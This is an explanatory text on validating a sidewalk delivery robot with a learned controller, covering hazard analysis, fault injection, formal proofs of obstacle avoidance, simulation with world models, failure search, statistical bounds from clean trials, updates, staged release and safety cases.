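To validate a robot, engineers collect evidence that it is safe enough for a particular job in a particular place. For the example robot, this begins with a drawing and continues for as long as the robots are in service. Engineers can measure the bumper, sonars and brakes directly and prove that a simple stopping rule works. They can only sample the learned controller's behavior, so the hardest part is working out how much a sample proves.

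### Hazard analysis

Before building anything, engineers list what could go wrong. One long-established method, failure mode and effects analysis, goes through the robot part by part and asks how each part could fail. This is one row for the bumper, turned on its side:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Part | front bumper |
| Failure | grit or ice jams it, so it no longer moves |
| Effect | both switches keep reporting "free" while the robot pushes against a person |
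| Detection | none while driving |
| Remedy | the charging dock presses the bumper before each trip, and the robot stays docked unless both switches open |

The usual remedies for bumper faults, duplicate switches and test pulses, don't detect a jammed bumper. Two switches with separate wires still give the same reading, and test pulses still pass through the intact wiring. The dock test does detect a jam, but if the bumper jams just after the robot leaves the dock, the robot completes the trip without contact protection.

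A table of failures also misses accidents in which every part works. Systems-theoretic process analysis, which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examines commands instead of parts. For each command, engineers ask when it would be dangerous to leave it out, give it at all, give it too early or too late, or end it too soon or too late. One unsafe control action for the example robot is "the safety controller stops the robot in the middle of a road crossing because a pedestrian walks past". The sonars, safety controller and brakes would all have worked as designed.

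This leads to new requirements, such as that the robot must wait at the kerb until the crossing is clear and must call an operator if it stops on the road. Cruise's car in San Francisco ended a command too soon when it moved off 0.05 seconds after stopping with a pedestrian underneath.

Neither method can show that the list of hazards is complete, but each hazard on it gives the engineers something to test.

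### Measuring detection, stopping and contact

Detection tests use the standard cylinders and objects that the standards leave out, such as a child-sized leg in a fur-lined boot. Engineers place each object at marked points around the robot; 24 directions and four distances give 96 positions per object. Repeating a reading without moving anything adds little, because a surface that reflects the pulse away from the sensor once will do so again. It is better to turn or shift the object slightly between readings.

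The stopping distance depends on the load and the ground. Suppose the robot's brakes produce at most 120 newtons, which slows the empty robot at 1.5 m/s². Carrying 20 kg of parcels, the robot slows at only 1.2 m/s² on level ground and about 0.71 m/s² down a 5% slope. With a response time of 0.2 s, the loaded robot needs 1.89 m to stop from full speed on that slope, compared with 1.05 m when empty on level ground. Engineers therefore have to measure the stopping distance at full load, on the steepest and most slippery surface the robot may use.

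Testers also need to repeat the test, because stopping distance varies from one stop to the next. If they make 59 stops, there is a 95% chance that the longest one exceeds the distance within which 95% of all stops finish, because the chance that all 59 finish within that distance is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 0.05. Some later stops could still be longer than the longest one measured, so the designer adds a margin.

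To measure contact force, engineers drive the robot into a force sensor mounted behind a spring about as stiff as the relevant part of the human body. They compare the peak force with the limit for an impact, and the force that remains after the robot stops with the limit for a squeeze. A robot that stops gently but keeps pressing on the sensor could meet the impact limit and still exceed the squeeze limit.

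### Causing faults on purpose

A hazard table states how the robot should react to a fault. In fault injection, engineers cause the fault and check:

| Injected fault | Expected reaction |
|---|---|
| cut one bumper wire | the robot stops and refuses to restart |
| join the two wires of one bumper switch | the robot stops at the next test pulse |
| cover one sonar with foam | the robot stops |
| freeze the main computer during "forward" | the watchdog starts a stop before the robot has gone 15 cm |
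| lower the sonars' supply from 5 to 4 volts | the robot stops before the sonars lose range |
| replace the learned controller with one that always commands full speed | the robot stops as far from a dummy as it did before |

The faults have to occur while the robot is driving at full speed or turning, since a robot that is already stationary can pass by staying still. An ordinary sonar would probably fail the foam test, because the foam absorbs the pulse and the reading looks like that of an empty pavement.

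The last test matters most for an interlock. Suppose a software error prevents the interlock from ever triggering, but the network by itself stops the robot before it hits the dummy in 99% of runs. The robot would have a 37% chance of completing 100 runs without a collision, and the engineers might conclude that the interlock works. With the full-speed controller, the robot would hit the dummy in the first run.

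The better the network drives the robot, the harder it is to notice a bad interlock. The interlock also has to stop the robot whatever the network commands, including commands that the current version never gives but a later one might.

Other commands can be worse than constant full speed. From 1 m/s, the example robot needs about 50% more distance to stop if the controller accelerates just as the person becomes detectable. Engineers should therefore add a test controller that accelerates at that moment, one that turns towards the dummy, one that reverses and one that sends random commands. On an arm, the worst command may be one that swings the elbow.

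In *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues tested one safety check with four learned controllers on a one-tenth-scale model racing car. Two of the controllers were trained by imitation learning and two by reinforcement learning, all on a track without obstacles. The check uses reachability analysis to compute a rough region guaranteed to contain every position the car could reach if it kept its current command, then narrows that region for as long as the control cycle allows. If the region touches a wall or an obstacle, a safety controller takes over, and the learned controller regains control only after giving safe commands for 25 cycles, or 1.25 seconds.

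The check does not examine the controllers, so the same software worked with a neural network that used camera images and with a single table of weights applied to laser readings. Musau and colleagues report that the software guided the car safely around obstacles that the controllers had not encountered in training. But all four controllers had learned to drive well, so they tested the software less severely than a controller that always commands full speed would. The method also assumes that the car has a map and that nothing on the map moves.

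### What a proof covers

Unlike a test, which covers one situation, a proof can cover every situation that a model allows. In *On Provably Safe Obstacle Avoidance for Autonomous Robotic Ground Vehicles* (2013), Mitsch, Ghorbal and Platzer proved that the dynamic window approach guarantees passive safety. This means that the robot has always stopped before any collision, even if the obstacles move in any direction at up to a known speed.

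Their model alternates between two steps. The controller chooses a command, and then the robot and the obstacles move for up to *ε* seconds. The controller may always brake, and a robot that has stopped may always stay where it is. It may choose another acceleration and turning rate only if the distance to the nearest obstacle is greater than

*v*²/2*b* + (*A*/*b* + 1)(*Aε*²/2 + *εv*) + *V*(*ε* + (*v* + *Aε*)/*b*)

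where *v* is the robot's speed, *b* its braking, *A* its greatest acceleration and *V* the obstacle's top speed. The first term is the braking distance. The second covers the worst case until the next decision, in which the robot accelerates as hard as it can and then has to brake from the higher speed. The third is how far the obstacle can travel in the meantime.

For the example robot at 1.5 m/s, with *A* and *b* both 1.5 m/s², *ε* = 0.2 s and a person walking at 1.6 m/s, the formula gives 3.65 m. If an overspeed monitor prevents the robot from going any faster, *A* is zero at top speed and the result falls to 2.97 m, the same as the separation formula for robot arms gives. To keep the proof simple, the researchers measured distance along two fixed axes and used the larger value. A person standing diagonally to those axes therefore has to be up to 41% further away, which increases the 2.97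 m to 4.2 m, just beyond the range of the sonars.

The original dynamic window approach scores the permitted commands and chooses the best one. Mitsch and colleagues left this step out and proved that every permitted command is safe. Their proof is useful for learned controllers because it holds however a network chooses among the permitted commands.

A computer program called KeYmaera checked the proof and completed 85% of the steps automatically. The researchers supplied the key ideas and simplified some of the arithmetic. The result depends on several assumptions:

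- The robot starts at a safe distance or standing still.
- It drives only forwards, in arcs or straight lines.
- Its brakes always deliver at least *b*, and its motors never exceed *A*.
- The controller makes a new decision at least every *ε* seconds.
- No obstacle moves faster than *V*.
- The software knows where the nearest obstacle is.

The researchers relaxed some of these assumptions in further proofs. An error in the robot's measured position simply adds to the required distance. Weak brakes increase it much more. If wet leaves can halve the braking, the required distance rises from 2.97 m to 5.32 m, because the person has more time to walk towards the robot while it slows down.

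The proof also doesn't prevent mistakes in applying its results. A table of worked examples in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, the extended version of the work, repeats the distances for stationary obstacles in the rows for moving ones. One row gives 0.61 m for a robot and an obstacle that both move at 1 m/s, but the formula gives 1.70 m. The error doesn't affect the proof, but a robot built using the number in the table would brake far too late.

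### Checking the assumptions on the street

Engineers can check some of these assumptions while the robot drives. In *ModelPlex*, Mitsch and Platzer (2016) describe a program that turns a verified model into a monitor. The monitor checks whether the model could have produced the change between consecutive measurements, and whether the model permits each command. If either check fails, a verified fallback, such as braking to a standstill, takes over.

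For example, suppose two sonar readings 0.2 s apart put a person at 3.5 m and then at 2.6 m. The example robot and somebody walking at 1.6 m/s can get at most 0.62 m closer in that time. The readings differ by 0.9 m, so the person must be running at about 3 m/s, and the proof no longer applies. The monitor makes the robot brake, but even if the brakes respond immediately, the robot is still moving at about 0.5 m/s when the runner reaches it.

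Mitsch and Platzer acknowledge that they can guarantee the fallback starts early enough only if there is a known bound on how far reality can depart from the model. Without one, the monitor still starts the fallback as soon as it detects a problem, but that may be too late. If a person returns no echo, the measurements fit the model and the monitor doesn't start the fallback.

### Simulating the learned part

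The proof assumes that the network could issue any command, so it doesn't show whether the robot will deliver parcels, how often it will rely on the interlock, or whether it will cause kinds of harm that can't be expressed as a distance. Engineers have to run the network to find out, and in simulation they can do this thousands of times without endangering anyone.

A conventional simulator calculates forces and draws the images that the robot's cameras would record, but it can be inaccurate even when the images look realistic. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) stresses that engineers have to run the same controllers in the simulator and on a real robot and compare the results.

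*X2Real* (2026) compares a robot arm's scores in simulation with its scores in the real world. The researchers rebuilt a real test booth in simulation and matched the lighting, objects and robot by hand. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.84, where 1 would mean that plotting one against the other gives a rising straight line. The controller, which had trained only on real data, did worse in the simulator. In one task, the real robot placed a spoon in a bowl at the first attempt, while the simulated one had more trouble. The researchers attribute the gap to the simulator's physics, its control software or its images.

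A learned world model replaces the calculated physics with a network trained on video. It receives a camera image and the robot's next actions, and generates the images that should follow. Engineers don't have to model every object by hand, which helps with cloth, liquids and people.

World models have recently become very good at comparing controllers. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 with RoboArena, a leaderboard based on real robots, across eight controllers. The comparison took 100 hours on one high-end graphics processor. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 for six controllers, each tested in the same 90 sessions. The first result is harder to achieve because each controller in *RoboWorld* had to react to the generated images, so errors could build up from step to step. The world model in the second paper received the controllers'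 action sequences and only had to show what would follow.

However, a high correlation doesn't mean that the predicted success rates are right. A simulator that added exactly 10 percentage points to every controller's success rate would have a perfect correlation of 1. Such errors are common, and they go in both directions:

- *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found that both of the world models it tested made tasks look easier than they were, although with only five real attempts per controller and task.
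- *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) also found slightly higher scores in the simulator, in four tasks with 20 starting positions each.
- Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, found the opposite. Their world model ranked eight versions of a Google DeepMind controller accurately, but predicted lower success rates than the real robots achieved.

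*DreamTrue* (2026) identifies one cause of overly high scores. When a gripper fails to grasp an object, a world model may still show the robot completing the task, probably because most training videos show successful grasps. Further training on the outcomes of different actions reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. The researchers measured this error against a conventional simulator, so the error compared with a real robot could be larger.

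This kind of error is worse for judging safety than for ranking controllers. A world model that turns a failed grasp into a successful one might also show the example robot passing safely behind a person whose heel it would have hit. Rare accidents also barely affect a correlation. If one controller hits a person once in 10,000 trips and another once in 1,000, a comparison over 90 sessions will almost certainly show no difference.

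In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) run a small number of trials both in reality and in simulation, then use the average difference to correct the results of a much larger number of simulated trials. For example, if the robot succeeds in 90% of 1,000 simulated trips, but its success rate is 6 percentage points lower in reality on the trips run both ways, the corrected estimate is 84%. The method also calculates a margin of error that is valid however inaccurate the simulator is.

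Badithela and colleagues found that adding simulated trials reduced the number of real trials needed for the same precision by only 20% to 25% with a good simulator, and not at all with a poor one. The method helps even less with rare accidents. If 50 paired trips, each run both in reality and in simulation, contain no collision, they can't show whether the simulator fails to reproduce real collisions, however many more simulated trips are run.

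### Searching for failures

In most random trials nothing happens, so an automated search can be used to look for dangerous encounters. For example, a program could simulate 100 encounters between the example robot and a person, with different walking speeds, directions and lighting, and keep the ten in which the robot came closest to the person. It would then vary these ten slightly, run them again, and repeat this until the robot hit the person or further variations no longer brought it closer.

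Choromanski and colleagues searched for unsafe behaviour in their world model. They used image-editing software to add hazards to pictures of a robot's workspace, then had a language model keep only the scenes in which the instruction was ambiguous and the danger depended on both the picture and the instruction. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the simulated robot touched a person's hand that was next to the block. When told to close a laptop, it did so with scissors still on the keyboard.

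The researchers then rebuilt these scenes with props, and the real robot behaved the same way, which is good evidence that such a search finds real problems. The search was limited to eight-second episodes. The world model also sometimes made objects appear from nowhere, so engineers have to confirm each failure on a real robot before acting on it. Scenes in which the world model wrongly shows safe behaviour are harder to catch, because nobody has a reason to rebuild them.

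*Gemini Robotics 1.5* describes a way to search for failures without video. One model generates difficult requests, the robot's model responds, and a third model evaluates the responses. In one case, the request was to point to an object that wasn't in the scene, and the robot's model pointed anyway.

A search can't measure the robot's accident rate, because the program selects encounters for being dangerous. Finding 20 collisions in 10,000 of these encounters doesn't mean the real rate is 0.2%. If the search finds no collisions, the robot may be safe or the search may be poor. One way to test the search is to plant a known fault in the controller and measure how long the search takes to find it.

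### How much a clean record proves

If a robot fails in a fraction *p* of independent trials, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, and it is about 3/*n*:

| Clean trials | Failure rate that is still possible |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

According to Badithela and colleagues, most robotics studies report results from only 20 to 40 real trials. A robot with a perfect record in such a study could still have a failure rate of 7% to 14%. After 100 clean runs past a dummy, the example robot could still hit a person in three of every hundred such encounters.

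The same rule applies to hours of operation, so showing that the rate is below one dangerous event per million hours takes about 3 million hours without one. One robot running day and night would need 342 years, while 1,000 robots running 16 hours a day would need 188 days. If one dangerous event occurs in that time, the total required rises to about 4.7 million hours.

A robot also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. If its true rate is one dangerous event in 3 million hours, three times better than required, it has only a 37% chance of completing the 3 million hours without one. A 188-day test may miss winter, when low sun and thick coats are common.

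Validation takes less time with an interlock because engineers can test it separately. Suppose the robot would hit somebody once in 100 hours without the interlock. Engineers can estimate this rate fairly well from 10,000 hours of recordings, which would contain about 100 such cases. If the interlock fails in at most one of 10,000 such situations, the robot hits somebody about once in a million hours. Showing this takes 30,000 tests without a failure, using the full-speed controller. At one test a minute, that is 500 hours of testing instead of 3 million.

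This calculation holds only if the tests resemble the situations in which the network actually fails, and if the network's failures and the interlock's have no common cause. Suppose that in one of every hundred such situations, the person is wearing a coat that absorbs the sonar pulse. The interlock then fails in 1% of these situations instead of 0.01%, and the robot hits somebody every 10,000 hours. If the engineers had tested only with standard cylinders, the interlock would have passed all 30,000 tests.

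### What a software update does to the evidence

Updating the network produces a different controller, so the old controller's clean hours are no longer direct evidence about the new one. Even a small amount of extra training can change how the network responds to scenes unrelated to the new data. If the company updates its 1,000 robots every month, each version completes at most 480,000 hours, which can show a rate below one dangerous event in 160,000 hours. The target is about six times stricter and requires 3 million hours on a single version.

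The evidence for the interlock remains valid after an update to the network if the update can't change the interlock, its sensors or the brakes. This is a practical reason to keep them separate from the network. But the accident rate also depends on how often the interlock has to prevent a collision. If an update raises this from once in 100 hours to once in ten hours, the robots will hit people ten times as often, even though the interlock works as before.

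A large fleet can measure this quickly. A thousand robots drive 16,000 hours in a day, in which the old network would have caused about 160 collisions without the interlock. If the recordings show 1,600 such cases with the new network, the company can withdraw the update the next day. Installing the update on ten robots first would be better. In a week, they would drive 1,120 hours and record about 11 such cases if the new network is no worse than the old one, or about 110 if it is ten times worse.

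Before updating deployed robots, engineers can test the new version on every encounter in which an earlier version failed. World models can also help compare versions, since they are better at ranking two versions than at predicting how either will perform. If the company also trains the network on these encounters, passing them proves very little.

Engineers have to repeat the fault injection and stopping tests after any update to the interlock itself, even if the only change is a new value for a safety distance.

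### Staged release

A company can't collect millions of hours before release, so it has to collect some of the evidence on public pavements. A staged release limits the harm that the robots could do in the meantime. For the example robot, the stages might be:

| Stage | Top speed | Conditions | Clean hours required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 m/s | closed yard, dummies only | none, but the robot must pass all bench tests |
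| 2 | 0.3 m/s | 10 robots on quiet pavements, each with an attendant | 3,000 |
| 3 | 0.8 m/s | 100 robots in one district | 30,000 |
| 4 | 1.5 m/s | 1,000 robots | 3 million, collected in service |

At ten hours a day, stage 2 takes a month and shows a rate below one dangerous event in 1,000 hours. That rate would be unacceptable at full speed, but at 0.3 m/s the robot has only about 4 joules of kinetic energy. However, a clean record at one stage is little evidence that the robot is ready for the next, because at 1.5 m/s it has 25 times as much energy and needs far more room to stop.

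The plan may also assume that attendants are more reliable than they are. The operator of Uber's test car in Tempe was looking at her phone, and an attendant who has walked beside a robot for three weeks without seeing a fault may well do the same.

### The safety case and its critics

A safety case brings the evidence together in a written argument that a particular machine is safe enough for a particular use. It starts with a main claim and divides it into smaller ones until evidence can support each of them directly. For the example robot, the main claim might be that it will stop before hitting anyone who walks towards it on an approved route. This depends on three further claims:

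- The sensors register the person in time. The evidence comes from the detection tests.
- The interlock stops the robot whatever the network commands. The evidence comes from fault injection, the measured stopping distances and the proof.
- Standing still is safe everywhere on the route. The evidence comes from a survey of crossings, cycle lanes and emergency exits.

Writing the argument down shows that the first claim is false at full speed, because the eight sonars leave gaps between their cones. Evidence for the other two claims can't make up for this, so the company would have to add sensors or limit the robot to a speed at which the bumper alone is enough.

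A company that wants to sell the robot might not write it down so plainly. Leveson, who developed the command-based hazard analysis, has criticised safety cases for encouraging confirmation bias, because people who have to argue that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and pay less attention to signs that it isn't. She prefers that analysts try to show how the system could be dangerous.

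The best-known example of a flawed safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. Soon after it was completed, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because the type had been flying for decades. They treated the work largely as paperwork and missed the danger of fuel reaching a hot pipe.

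Defenders of safety cases reply that the bias doesn't come from the document. A company that fills in a checklist can be just as convinced that its robot is safe, but the checklist doesn't show how the company reached that conclusion. A written argument gives a reviewer specific claims to challenge. Some also want each claim accompanied by the reasons it might be wrong and evidence that addresses each reason.

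The reply is reasonable, but it depends on the reviewer. An independent adviser supported the Nimrod's safety case without checking it properly. A reviewer needs access to the robot as well as the document, enough time to run tests such as the one with the full-speed controller, and the authority to stop the release.

It also helps to set the limits before the results are in, because agreeing on them will be much harder once a thousand robots are earning money. For example, the company could commit in writing to returning all its robots to 0.3 m/s if the recordings show that the network would have hit somebody more than once in 50 hours.
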